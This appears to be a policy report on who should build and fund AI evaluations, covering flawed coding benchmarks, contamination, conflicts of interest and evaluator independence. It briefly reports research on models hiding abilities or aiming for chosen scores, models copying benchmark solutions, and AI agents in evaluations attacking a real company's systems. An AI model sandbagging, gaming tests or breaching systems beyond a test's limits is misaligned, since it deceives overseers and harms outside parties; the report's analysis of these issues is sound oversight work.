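General support suits this work better than a grant for one new test. A foundation can't predict in 2024 that a test will need a larger text limit in late 2025 or an audit in 2026. A funder that prefers project grants could set aside money for two or three years of upkeep and let the recipient decide how to spend it.

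### Who can make a grant recipient fix a mistake?

Government ministers had no power to order Epoch to disclose its funding or correct FrontierMath's answer key. Epoch changed its disclosure rules after public criticism and audited the problems after OpenAI noticed errors, and in both cases it published what had gone wrong. But FrontierMath was famous, and the largest AI companies advertised their scores on it. A little-known biosecurity test with the same proportion of errors might not have attracted critics or a company willing to pay for an audit.

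Inspect Evals is easier to check because its code is public, so anyone who finds a mistake can point to it and propose a correction. The UK institute pays for the upkeep, so members of Parliament can ask ministers what the public is getting. However, many organisations use the collection, and Abbas and colleagues warn that an error in it could spread across the field. They also worry that everyone might come to rely on the same few tests and overlook abilities those tests don't measure.

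Replication is the best protection against wrong results that grants offer, but the funder has to plan for it. If two groups build separate tests of the same danger, they can discover that their results disagree, but if they both run the same faulty questions, they will get the same wrong answer unless one of them examines the questions. Inspect Evals' maintainers complain that organisations waste computing by repeating each other's runs, and they would like a shared database of trusted results. Such a database would free money for building separate tests.

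A funder could require recipients to publish their model settings and a record of every change to the test, at almost no cost. It could also withhold the final payment until another group had reproduced the main result. For a private test, that group would need to see the questions, so the funder should secure its access before work begins. Under the FrontierMath agreement, Epoch would have had to ask OpenAI for permission to share them.

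## What do AI companies gain and lose by building their own evaluations?

An AI company can test its own model without anyone's permission. It can start while the model is still training, use a version that never refuses requests, examine the model's internals, and repeat the test whenever the model improves. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) says the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, calls for evaluations before, during and after training. An outside builder who gets a few days with a finished model can't test it throughout its development.

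Company staff also know a lot about elicitation. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, argues in a report on third-party assessment that internal teams know their own systems deeply. The Forum's members benefit from this argument, but it is hard to dispute. Still, companies don't always find the best setup themselves. On a short version of the coding test SWE-bench, GPT-4 solved 2.7% of tasks with an early scaffold and 28.3% with a better one, and OpenAI credits much of the progress in scaffolds to the wider community.

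Computing power is a clearer advantage. In one audit, OpenAI used 64 attempts by a model at each task. That makes 32,000 attempts for a test with 500 tasks, whereas the volunteers who maintain Inspect Evals often limit themselves to $100 for a whole test. A company also avoids the delay of tendering. Deloitte's contract with the UK government took six months to arrange, and in that time a company could have built a test, found flaws in it and built another.

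Thurnherr and colleagues also note a fairness argument that AI companies should bear most of the cost of evaluating advanced models because they gain the most from them. A company that builds its own tests automatically pays for them. But a government could also charge companies a fee and give the money to someone else to build the tests, so the argument is stronger support for making companies pay than for letting them do the building.

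### Where a conflict of interest can enter

An AI company benefits when its model scores low on tests of danger and high on tests of usefulness. It can influence either score without faking a result.

A company's commercial interests can influence its evaluations from the start, when it chooses which risks to test. A company that sells a coding assistant has commercial reasons to build coding tests, but fewer reasons to test whether lonely customers become dependent on its chatbot. If it never builds the second test, that risk can go unmeasured without the company having to hide a bad result.

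The company then decides how hard the tasks should be. A model will fail very hard tasks for years, which looks reassuring even if easier tasks would already have revealed a danger. Faulty marking can also give false reassurance, because a test that rejects correct answers makes a model look less capable than it is.

Elicitation is probably the hardest part for outsiders to judge. If a model gets a low score on a biological weapons test, its maker can accept the score or spend another month on prompts and tools to try to raise it. On a coding test that customers care about, it would probably spend the month. Thurnherr and colleagues also cite research showing that people can prompt or train a model to hide particular abilities or aim for a chosen score. An evaluator who sees only the model's outputs would struggle to detect this.

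Someone also has to set the threshold. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI chose the 80th-percentile expert score, and every model it tested scored below that. Some of the models might have crossed a threshold set at the median expert's score. Both thresholds are defensible, so whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on who sets it.

Finally, the company sees the result before anyone else. It can publish the result, leave it out, or say the test is flawed. Because tests often are flawed, outsiders find that claim difficult to assess.

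This can happen even when everyone is honest, because people check surprising results more carefully than welcome ones, and an AI company's employees welcome different results than a regulator would.

### OpenAI and the coding tests

SWE-bench, an academic test from 2023, gives a model the code of a software project and a description of a problem. The model has to change the code to fix the problem, and hidden tests check whether it succeeded. The problems and tests come from real repairs to 12 open-source projects.

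OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track how well models could act on their own, but it found that some tasks were almost impossible. For example, one hidden test required the exact wording of a warning message that the problem description never mentioned. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks. Three engineers rated each task, and OpenAI removed it if any of them raised a serious objection. This eliminated 68.3% of the tasks, and OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's creators to turn 500 of the rest into SWE-bench Verified.

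OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the new version of SWE-bench, compared with 16% on the old one. Some of the improvement came from an easier mix of tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty. OpenAI said it was concerned that the old version underestimated what models could do, which is a more dangerous mistake in a safety assessment than overestimating it. The higher score made the model look more dangerous to a safety team, but it also made the model look better to customers, so in this case OpenAI's commercial interest happened to coincide with the public's interest in safety.

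Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't consistently solve. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

That percentage overstates what the audit showed about the whole test, because OpenAI chose tasks that a model was failing. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, and the total could be higher because OpenAI didn't audit the rest. If no model could solve those 82 without having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most 83.6%, less than three points above the record.

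Some of the test's answers had been in models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to check what they had memorized. All three could reproduce details of certain tasks or their official solutions. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test and urged other companies to do the same.

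This shows both self-correction and weak initial checks. OpenAI published evidence against a test it had created and against its own model's scores, but about one in six of the tasks its reviewers had passed turned out to be faulty. The reviewers in 2024 had an excuse, since they had no strong model to try the tasks. For example, one hidden test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the problem description didn't give. A reviewer can easily miss that, but it becomes obvious when several models fail with the same error.

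The contamination is harder to excuse. OpenAI warned in August 2024 that models had probably seen these tasks, which came from public code, but it took another 18 months to announce that the scores no longer meant much.

OpenAI's audit was also limited because it studied tasks that o3 often failed. This could reveal tests that reject good solutions, but was unlikely to reveal tests that accept bad ones. Outsiders had already found many of the latter. *SWE-Bench+* (2024) examined 251 solutions that had passed the original SWE-bench and found that in about a third of cases the task description contained the solution.

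SWE-bench Verified runs only some of each project's tests. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of the tests on passing solutions from three coding tools, and an average of 7.8% failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find differences between the remaining solutions and the human repairs, and checked a sample of the differences by hand. They concluded that the tools' scores were 6.2 percentage points too high. In later work described in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), stronger tests rejected about 20% of the top 30 entries' passing solutions, and every entry changed rank.

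Errors like these inflate the models' scores, so a company that sells a coding tool has little commercial reason to look for them. Another, innocent explanation is that OpenAI may have concentrated on scores that were too low, which are more dangerous in a safety assessment than scores that are too high. But customers were using the same scores to choose products.

### Dropping a second test

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI. OpenAI had found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though it conceded that the test wasn't perfect. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation less than five months later, in its July 2026 paper *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

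An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated them, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30% of the public tasks. This time it also counted tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, more than twice the share that the agents found.

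OpenAI had a commercial reason to drop SWE-bench Pro. Its coding product, Codex, had scored 31 points on the test with GPT-5.5, compared with 64 to 84 on other tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in June, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories. The removal raised Codex's index score from 65 to 76, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8. OpenAI published its criticism of the test in the same week that it released a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

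Scale AI had reason to defend its own test but later found at least as many problems with it, which weakens the suspicion, reasonable in July, that the criticism was an excuse. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Scale, describes repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks. *One to More, More to One* (2026), by another group, describes removing 113 tasks before using the test, counting only tasks with published evidence of a particular fault.

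| Who checked SWE-bench Pro | Tasks affected | What counted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | Judged broken |
| OpenAI, group of engineers | 249 | Judged broken |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | Repaired or removed for any reason |
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | Removed because of published evidence |

In 228 of the 480 tasks, the main repair was to the grading setup or the computing environment. That leaves 252, close to the engineers' 249, although the two lists may contain different tasks.

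OpenAI seems to have released evidence on few of the individual tasks in its audit. Of the 113 tasks, 112 came from an independent researcher's audit and only one from OpenAI's, though OpenAI's examples may have overlapped with the other audit. OpenAI's estimate of 30% was about right, but outsiders had little evidence for judging it.

The repairs weren't very expensive. Scale's 23 contracted engineers spent 404 hours reviewing the tasks, which would cost about $40,000 at $100 an hour. When one engineer rewrote a task's instructions, a second engineer, who hadn't seen the original, had to solve it from the new text alone. Scale could have done this review before releasing the test, and OpenAI could have paid for a review of a sample of the tasks before recommending the test to everyone.

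Dan and colleagues also found that one leading model had copied official solutions from the internet on 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked the source, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. SWE-bench Pro had rejected some good solutions and accepted copied ones, and an overall score can look plausible when such errors partly cancel out. The repaired version has fewer errors, but Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of its tasks, which leaves almost no room to measure differences between the best models.

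This history shows that a company can be right about a test and still choose to speak up when it is convenient. OpenAI selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified and a data company built SWE-bench Pro, and both tests had serious faults, so the history isn't evidence that AI companies are worse at building tests than others.

OpenAI now wants experts to write tests privately. That should reduce contamination, but it would also shut out people like Wang and colleagues, who could check SWE-bench Verified because anyone could download it. A company that keeps its tests private needs to let somebody else inspect them.

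### What only Anthropic can count

Outsiders sometimes lack the data to build a test. AI systems that do much of the work of building their successors could speed up progress and make it harder for people to keep control. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how far this has gone, because they test what a model can do, not how much work it does inside an AI company. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase.

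In September, Anthropic published a prototype called the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, full autonomy. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, it does most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic examined Slack messages and other work records and found that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, meaning work at AL4, up from below 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was fully autonomous.

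Anthropic published other figures that no outsider could collect and that it could have kept private. About 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August. A monitoring system checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development went to safety work. These figures are useful to anyone deciding whether to regulate this kind of automation.

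The 26% figure calls for more caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, as the company acknowledges. Raters have to distinguish "large portions" of a task from "most" of it, and close direction from supervision, so many cases will be borderline. At least 64% of the work was rated AL3, just below the level that counts as leading. If a tenth of that work belonged at AL4, the true figure would be about 32%. Errors in the other direction could put it well below 26%. If Anthropic used a newer model to rate the August records than the February ones, some of the increase could come from the change of rater. Having one model rate both sets would rule that out.

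It's unclear which result Anthropic would prefer. A high figure could attract investors by suggesting that the company is ahead of its rivals, and Nolan (2026) noted in June that Anthropic was preparing to go public. A high figure also supports Anthropic's argument that the industry should slow down. But it could frighten regulators and customers, who might prefer to hear that people still do most of the work. Readers therefore can't correct for the company's bias by assuming the true figure is lower.

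No outsider has checked the 26%, but METR has reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument about automated research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questions the company's use of staff surveys, because METR's own research found that people answer such questions inaccurately. It also objects that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. The new index does better on both points, since it uses work records and measures partial automation. Outsiders can criticize a company's reasoning when it is published, but to check the index they would need to see the records.

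### When tests reached real systems

In 2026, AI models reached real computer systems during evaluations run by several kinds of organisation. In July, AI agents in one of OpenAI's own evaluations attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Similar incidents happened in tests that the security firm Irregular ran for several AI companies, and in the UK AI Security Institute's own tests in July.

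| Who built or configured the test | Type of builder |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | AI company testing its own model |
| Irregular | Vendor working for AI companies |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body |

The type of builder doesn't explain why these failures happened. An AI company's staff know the model best, a security firm specialises in computer security, and a government institute has no product to sell, but none of these advantages prevented an incident. A more likely common factor is that each builder gave a capable model a hacking task and had to make sure it could reach only the intended targets. A mistake in that setup can be serious whoever makes it.

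Three sets of incidents are too few to compare how careful the builders are. A fair comparison would require knowing how many hacking tests each kind of builder ran, how capable the models were and how many incidents went unnoticed. AI companies do most of the evaluations in their own reports, so they might have more accidents than others even if they took the same care.

The type of organization that builds an evaluation may matter more for how quickly someone notices a problem. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, according to Fortune (2026). The next day OpenAI, which was running the test that caused the attack, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data had been affected. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on July 19. On July 20, four days after Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it said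 so publicly on July 21. OpenAI later conceded that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response.

OpenAI controlled the model, the test environment and the records, so it could investigate quickly once it suspected it was responsible. When a vendor runs a test for an AI company, the two may split control of these, and each may assume the other is watching. A vendor with several clients can also repeat the same configuration mistake for all of them. But if it notices the mistake, it can fix it for everyone, whereas an AI company may keep what it learns to itself. OpenAI published a technical report in August partly so that other companies could learn from it.

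It would therefore be better to have someone other than the builder check the limits of a hacking test's environment before the model starts, whether the builder is a company, a vendor or a government. Handing the tests to a different kind of builder is a poor remedy.

### Rules for companies that build their own tests

A government could accept that AI companies will build many of their own evaluations, and could try to make the results trustworthy. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest requiring companies to build certain tests, as long as outsiders can verify that the tests work. They also suggest that governments ask whether a public body could detect a bad test, and how long that would take.

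SWE-bench Verified is a rather discouraging example. Although the test was public and popular, Wang and colleagues did not publish their findings until seven months after its release, and OpenAI took 18 months to abandon it.

Verification also works better for some tests than for others. Thurnherr and colleagues would consider such requirements, alongside tests by funded third parties, for hacking tests that need only black-box access and for human uplift studies in biology. Hacking tests are a good choice because another team can rerun them and see whether the model completes the attack, but uplift studies are less suitable because laboratory trials are hard to repeat. Thurnherr and colleagues assume in their memo that uplift studies cost relatively little to develop, which seems doubtful for anything beyond questions on a screen.

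Advance registration would address several of the conflicts with fewer resources. Before testing a model, a company would file a dated description of the risk, the tasks, how it plans to elicit the model's capabilities, and the score it would consider alarming. If the details could help an attacker, it would file them confidentially with a public body. The company could still change its plans, but it would have to record when and why. The UK institute already writes most of its reports before it gets access to a model, so the practice is feasible.

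Registration makes it harder for a company to move a threshold after seeing the score. It also makes unpublished tests visible, if the company has to report on everything it registers. Otherwise it could register 50 tests and report only the best ten. But a company could still register convenient risks or tasks that no model will solve for years, so someone with relevant expertise would have to read the plans.

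It would also be useful to require a company that stops using a test to publish a final score for its newest model, its reasons for stopping and a list of the faulty tasks. For SWE-bench Pro, readers could then have compared OpenAI's criticism with its new model's result, and other researchers could have removed the same tasks. OpenAI had already done most of the work needed to compile that list.

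Thurnherr and colleagues also propose that companies report the evaluations they build or run. The public would get a version without trade secrets or dangerous details, and a public body would get a fuller one. The fuller version could include results that companies leave out of their system cards. But a company that must report every bad result has a reason not to look for one, so governments would also need to list tests that companies must run. They would need staff who can understand the reports too, and the American testing centre, which has $10 million a year, might struggle to read many of them.

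Outside replication provides stronger evidence than a report because it doesn't depend on the company's own account. For instance, Epoch AI runs 484 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks on its own computers (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*). This is fairly easy because the test is public and the models are commercially available. To replicate a private test of an unreleased model, outsiders need almost the same version of the model and full documentation of the original procedure, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes is often difficult to get.

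The Frontier Model Forum recommends concentrating outside checks on surprising results and on scores close to a threshold, which would save money. It also describes methodology reviews, in which outsiders examine the design of a test without running it. These reviews are most useful early, when the company can still change the test, but they miss mistakes that appear only when a model tries the tasks. Both kinds of check are sensible. However, the Forum describes voluntary practice, so the company decides whom to invite and when. A public body could instead pick a few results from each company's reports and choose a team to repeat them.

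Anthropic's index would be a good candidate for outside validation. Anthropic thinks other AI companies could produce the same measure from their own data, with third-party validation (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). An outside team could validate the index by drawing 200 pieces of work at random and having people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If the true figure were 26%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points, small enough to detect a large bias in the ratings. The team would need to read confidential messages about unreleased models. Anthropic has said it will give embedded outside evaluators access comparable to that of its employees (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*), so they could do the work if Anthropic lets them publish the result.

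## Can outside evaluation builders be independent of the companies whose models they test?

An outside builder that wants to try its questions on an unreleased model needs the AI company's cooperation. The company decides which version the builder gets, when, and for how long. Some evaluators also take money or free computing power from AI companies, or share an office with their staff.

In December 2025 eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists METR, SecureBio, RAND and the research nonprofit Transluce among the founders, and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the standard as saying that evaluators need enough time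 and computing power, control over their methods and how they present the results, and at least the freedom to send the model any prompts they choose, ideally with access to its internals as well.

An evaluator that can't get these conditions may go ahead anyway and tell readers what was missing.

### Four days with GPT-6 Astra

SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its GPT-6 Astra assessment after OpenAI agreed to give it five business days with the model before release. It then got only four, according to the disclosure that NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes. The same disclosure notes that AEF-1 says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

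OpenAI had allowed slightly more time for testing an earlier model, GPT-5.5. SecureBio had access to two versions of it from April 2 to April 9, 2026, which is six weekdays. Two cases are too few to show a trend, but other evaluators have the same complaint. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before its release. He expects this to get worse.

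A short window harms some parts of an evaluation more than others. SecureBio had written its biology questions long before Astra existed, and they can be run on a model quickly. Elicitation is harder to do in a short time. If the evaluators discover on the third day that a model keeps failing because it misreads a tool's output, they have one day left to fix the tool and repeat the test. They may also have to drop longer tasks, in which the model works as an agent. Even with more time to test GPT-5.5, SecureBio described its results on such tasks as less conclusive than its results on written questions.

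These problems mostly push scores down, which on a test of dangerous knowledge suits the company, whether or not OpenAI intended it.

Twenty business days is a long time to hold back a product while competitors release theirs. A company could reduce the delay by sharing an earlier version so that evaluators could get their tools working, but they would still need to repeat the tests on the final version. SecureBio asks for models as close as possible to what the public will get.

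Whether outside evaluation builders can be independent is currently up to the company whose models they test. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to work with third parties on deeper testing "when available and feasible". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework a score of 25% for its commitment to having outsiders replicate evaluations.

AEF-1 helped here, since without the disclosure readers might have assumed SecureBio had all the time it needed. But OpenAI faced no penalty for the lost day beyond some awkward publicity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies have all the bargaining power. If an evaluator refuses poor terms, the company releases the model without that evaluator's test. The members of the AI Evaluator Forum would have more leverage if they all refused to work with less than, say, ten days, because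 companies have few other evaluators to turn to. However, a company that doesn't have to use outside evaluators could respond by using none.

### Money, free computing and friends

SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of its assessments and does other assessments without payment. It says in each public report whether it was paid, and it refuses any payment that depends on the results. The AI company can read the report before publication and point out confidential business information, but it can't remove an unfavourable finding.

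SecureBio's rules also protect the test. Companies don't get the answers to its private tasks and may not train on any part of its evaluations. They see only overall scores, so they can't work out which tasks their model failed and improve it on those. SecureBio also keeps a set of tasks that it shares with nobody, which it uses to check for leaks. SecureBio is in a much stronger position than Epoch AI was with FrontierMath, whose problems OpenAI owned. But SecureBio wrote its own rules, and readers have to take its word for most of them.

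METR says it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees, apart from free use of their products. But in a disclosure that NPR quotes, METR wrote that its work with unreleased models and its free computing "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people on the evaluation in question had close personal relationships with company employees.

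METR deserves credit for disclosing this, since all seven outside reports that Staufer and colleagues graded on such disclosures scored zero. It has also criticised companies it relies on, for example in its review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. It's harder to know what METR leaves out. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that evaluators may soften their conclusions because they want access to the next model. Several METR employees contributed to that paper, so the warning comes partly from people who face this pressure.

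Personal ties to AI companies are hard to avoid in such a small field. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that only a few hundred people work full time on outside safety evaluation of the most advanced models. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluations for the British government, told NPR that anyone with the necessary expertise has probably had contact with the companies. Some evaluators may own shares in them. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that former employees often can't sell their shares for some time after leaving.

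*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends cooling-off periods for people who move in either direction between AI companies and auditors. A one-year wait would make it harder to hire the engineers who know most about elicitation. As with contractors, a less restrictive rule would bar them only from testing particular models, in this case their former employer's.

Evaluators funded by donations have a different conflict of interest. Leicht observes in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the foundations behind many prominent evaluators also fund policy groups that campaign for more evaluations. These groups are in effect lobbying for work for the evaluators. He adds that alarming results attract more attention than dull ones. Donor-funded builders may therefore favour tests that produce frightening headlines, while builders that depend on a company's goodwill may avoid them. A foundation grant removes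 the need for that goodwill but can strengthen the incentive to produce alarming results.

Leicht would prefer evaluators to be ordinary businesses with no political mission, hired by governments or civil society groups. But AI companies have far more money to spend on evaluations than civil society does, so a firm looking for customers would probably end up working for the AI companies.

### Accenture inside Anthropic

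In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced that staff from Accenture, a large consulting firm, would become the field's first embedded third-party evaluators, with access to the company much like that of its employees. Accenture has a separate partnership with Anthropic to get businesses to use Anthropic's AI tools. NPR found that the two companies' press releases on the evaluation work didn't mention this potential conflict of interest.

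Embedding evaluators in AI companies could solve much of the access and time problem. An evaluator who works inside the company for months doesn't have to fit all the work into four days, and can build tests from records that outsiders never see, such as those behind Anthropic's index of automated research. Accenture is also large enough to survive losing one client, unlike a small nonprofit.

But if Accenture's evaluators found a model unsafe for businesses, they would damage a product their colleagues promote. Koivula and Tlaie recall the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. There is no evidence of anything similar at Accenture, whose work had barely begun. Anthropic could remove much of the doubt by choosing an embedded evaluator that sells nothing else to it or with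 it. It could also let the evaluators publish without its approval once trade secrets are removed.

### Who writes the test and who runs it

Adan and colleagues separate design authority, which is control over what an evaluation tests and how it scores the answers, from infrastructure authority, which is control over the computing, data, funding and model access that the evaluation depends on. They consider an evaluator independent only if it has both, because it must be able to choose its tests, publish the results, and repeat the work later without anyone else's permission.

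They applied this to twelve African projects from 2022 to 2025, using public documents. Three researchers classified each project separately and then settled their disagreements. Two of the projects ran no models, and in two others no African author had a role in design or analysis. That leaves eight in which the researchers could rate the African evaluators' independence:

| Project | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Independence |
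|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya's part in a joint multilingual test | External | External | None |
| Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Shared | External | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (tests in African languages) | African | External | Partial |
| Lelapa AI (a small language model) | African | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) | African | African | High |
| SAfriSenti (judging the sentiment of text) | African | African | High |

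Evaluators that designed their own tests but did not fully control their infrastructure were at most partly independent. IrokoBench, for example, designed its own test but relied on five short-term sources of computing, each requiring a separate application.

Part of this finding follows from the definitions, as Adan and colleagues acknowledge. They count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so a team that borrows its computing is unlikely to score high. They also treat a foundation grant as under the evaluator's control but a company's free credits as only partly under it. That is reasonable during the grant, but the Hewlett Foundation, which funded Sunbird's computing, can decline to pay again. The two projects with high independence also did fairly modest work; Sunbird's study used about 20 hours on advanced chips. None of the twelve projects had access to a commercial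 model before its release or to its internals, so the study provides no example of a highly independent evaluator with that access.

The joint exercises reveal more about governments. An international network of AI safety institutes carried out three between November 2024 and July 2025, and Adan and colleagues recorded the role of each of the ten members. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but the lead institute ran them and scored them with its own tools. Of the four institutes outside the lead group that contributed substantially to the design, only Kenya's had no record of running a model.

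There is no record of Canada running one in any of the exercises either, so a lack of national wealth can't be the whole explanation. Both countries may have been happy with the division of labour, and the reports may leave out some of what they did.

The division still left Kenyan staff with little control over the automated scoring tool, though they speak Kiswahili and were well placed to notice a bad score. In the third exercise, the tool was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Similarly, an outside builder that hands its questions to an AI company may know exactly what a good answer looks like but never see the answers that the company's software marked wrong.

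### An experiment with pollution auditors

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best experimental evidence on whether it matters who pays an evaluator. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have regular environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. An auditor who reported illegal pollution risked losing a customer.

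The researchers worked with the state's pollution regulator and 473 plants over two years. They randomly placed 233 plants in a new system and left the rest in the old one. Under the new system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, who was paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff then went back to repeat a random fifth of the auditor's readings, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

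Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants they audited also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reductions coming from the worst polluters.

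This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives can change both what it reports and what the audited company does. But the researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from central payment alone. A central fund for AI evaluators without random assignment and back-checks would include only part of what worked.

Evaluating an AI model also takes more judgment than the Gujarat audits, which measured known pollutants against a legal limit. An AI evaluation builder has to decide what to measure and often what counts as too much. A back-check can catch an evaluator who misreports a score, but it can't show that the evaluator picked the wrong danger or wrote questions that were too easy. To find that out, a funder would have to pay another group to build a separate test of the same danger, which costs far more than another visit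 to a factory.

Random assignment needs enough auditors who can do the same work. NPR quotes an estimate of a few dozen AI evaluation organisations worldwide, and far fewer can build a virology test. Choosing at random between two of them would do little to weaken their ties to the companies.

The Gujarat plants also had to let the auditor in, whereas an AI company can usually refuse an evaluator access or grant it for only four days. The auditors in Gujarat were reporting false numbers on a large scale, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do this. The pressure on METR and SecureBio is subtler, so changing who pays them would probably have a smaller effect than it did in Gujarat.

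### Taking the choice away from the company

Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) contains the proposal closest to the Gujarat system. A federal body would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each audit. A company would no longer pick its auditor, and an auditor wouldn't lose a customer by writing a harsh report. Part of the money would help new auditors enter the market.

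The clearinghouse's biggest weakness is that companies would choose whether to pay the fees. The plants in the Gujarat experiment already had to be audited. If AI companies can stay out, the careful ones may pay for the system while the careless ones ignore it, and any company can leave after one harsh report. Congress could make the fee compulsory or require membership for federal contracts, but either would be harder to pass.

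Garcia and Siegel Singh want private auditors under public oversight because, they say, recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent. But the same political pressure that stopped CAISI's publications could reach a clearinghouse, and whoever controlled the clearinghouse would control accreditation for the whole industry. The plan could also add delay if the clearinghouse looked for an auditor only when a company announced a new model, because the search could take the whole 10 to 14 days. It would be better to assign auditors to each company a year at a time, before anyone knows which models will come out.

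The clearinghouse would do less for the independence of builders than for that of auditors, because it could assign an excellent auditor who still runs the company's own tests. To change who builds the tests, it would have to spend some of the fees on new evaluations and let the auditor choose which tests to use.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. They suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the top companies. A single $50 million payment would be five times CAISI's annual budget. The fund would grow as companies spent more, so it could pay for the yearly upkeep of tests as well as new ones.

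AI companies would probably have a lot of influence over a fund they pay for jointly. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, to bring the founding members together and provide the first money. They propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund with advice from civil society, partly because competitors who pool their resources can face antitrust problems. This would help, but the nonprofit's staff would know that companies might stop their voluntary payments if it funded a test that stopped a profitable release. Legally requiring companies to pay would make the fund much safer. The fund should also refuse the kind of terms OpenAI had with FrontierMath.

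They would also rotate evaluators between companies after a set period, as British listed companies must do with their auditors. Rotation makes evaluators less likely to grow too close to a company, but it moves them on just as they have learned how to get the best out of that company's models.

Insurers could pay instead. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that they want accurate estimates of risk because they lose money when an estimate is too low. That seems plausible for ordinary accidents, but an insurer has no claims history for an engineered pandemic and might be bankrupted by one. *Frontier AI Auditing* finds little evidence on any of the alternatives and doesn't recommend one.

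### Who would accredit the evaluators?

A fund or clearinghouse must decide who qualifies for its money. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes several tiers of certification, with endorsements for specialities, and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw them. The nonprofit would be modeled on the American board that oversees the accountants of public companies. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could update them as quickly as the industry changes.

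Accreditation would help a policymaker who has never heard of METR or SecureBio tell a serious evaluator from a marketing firm. It would also make evaluators easier to punish for hiding conflicts of interest, since the main penalty now is a worse reputation.

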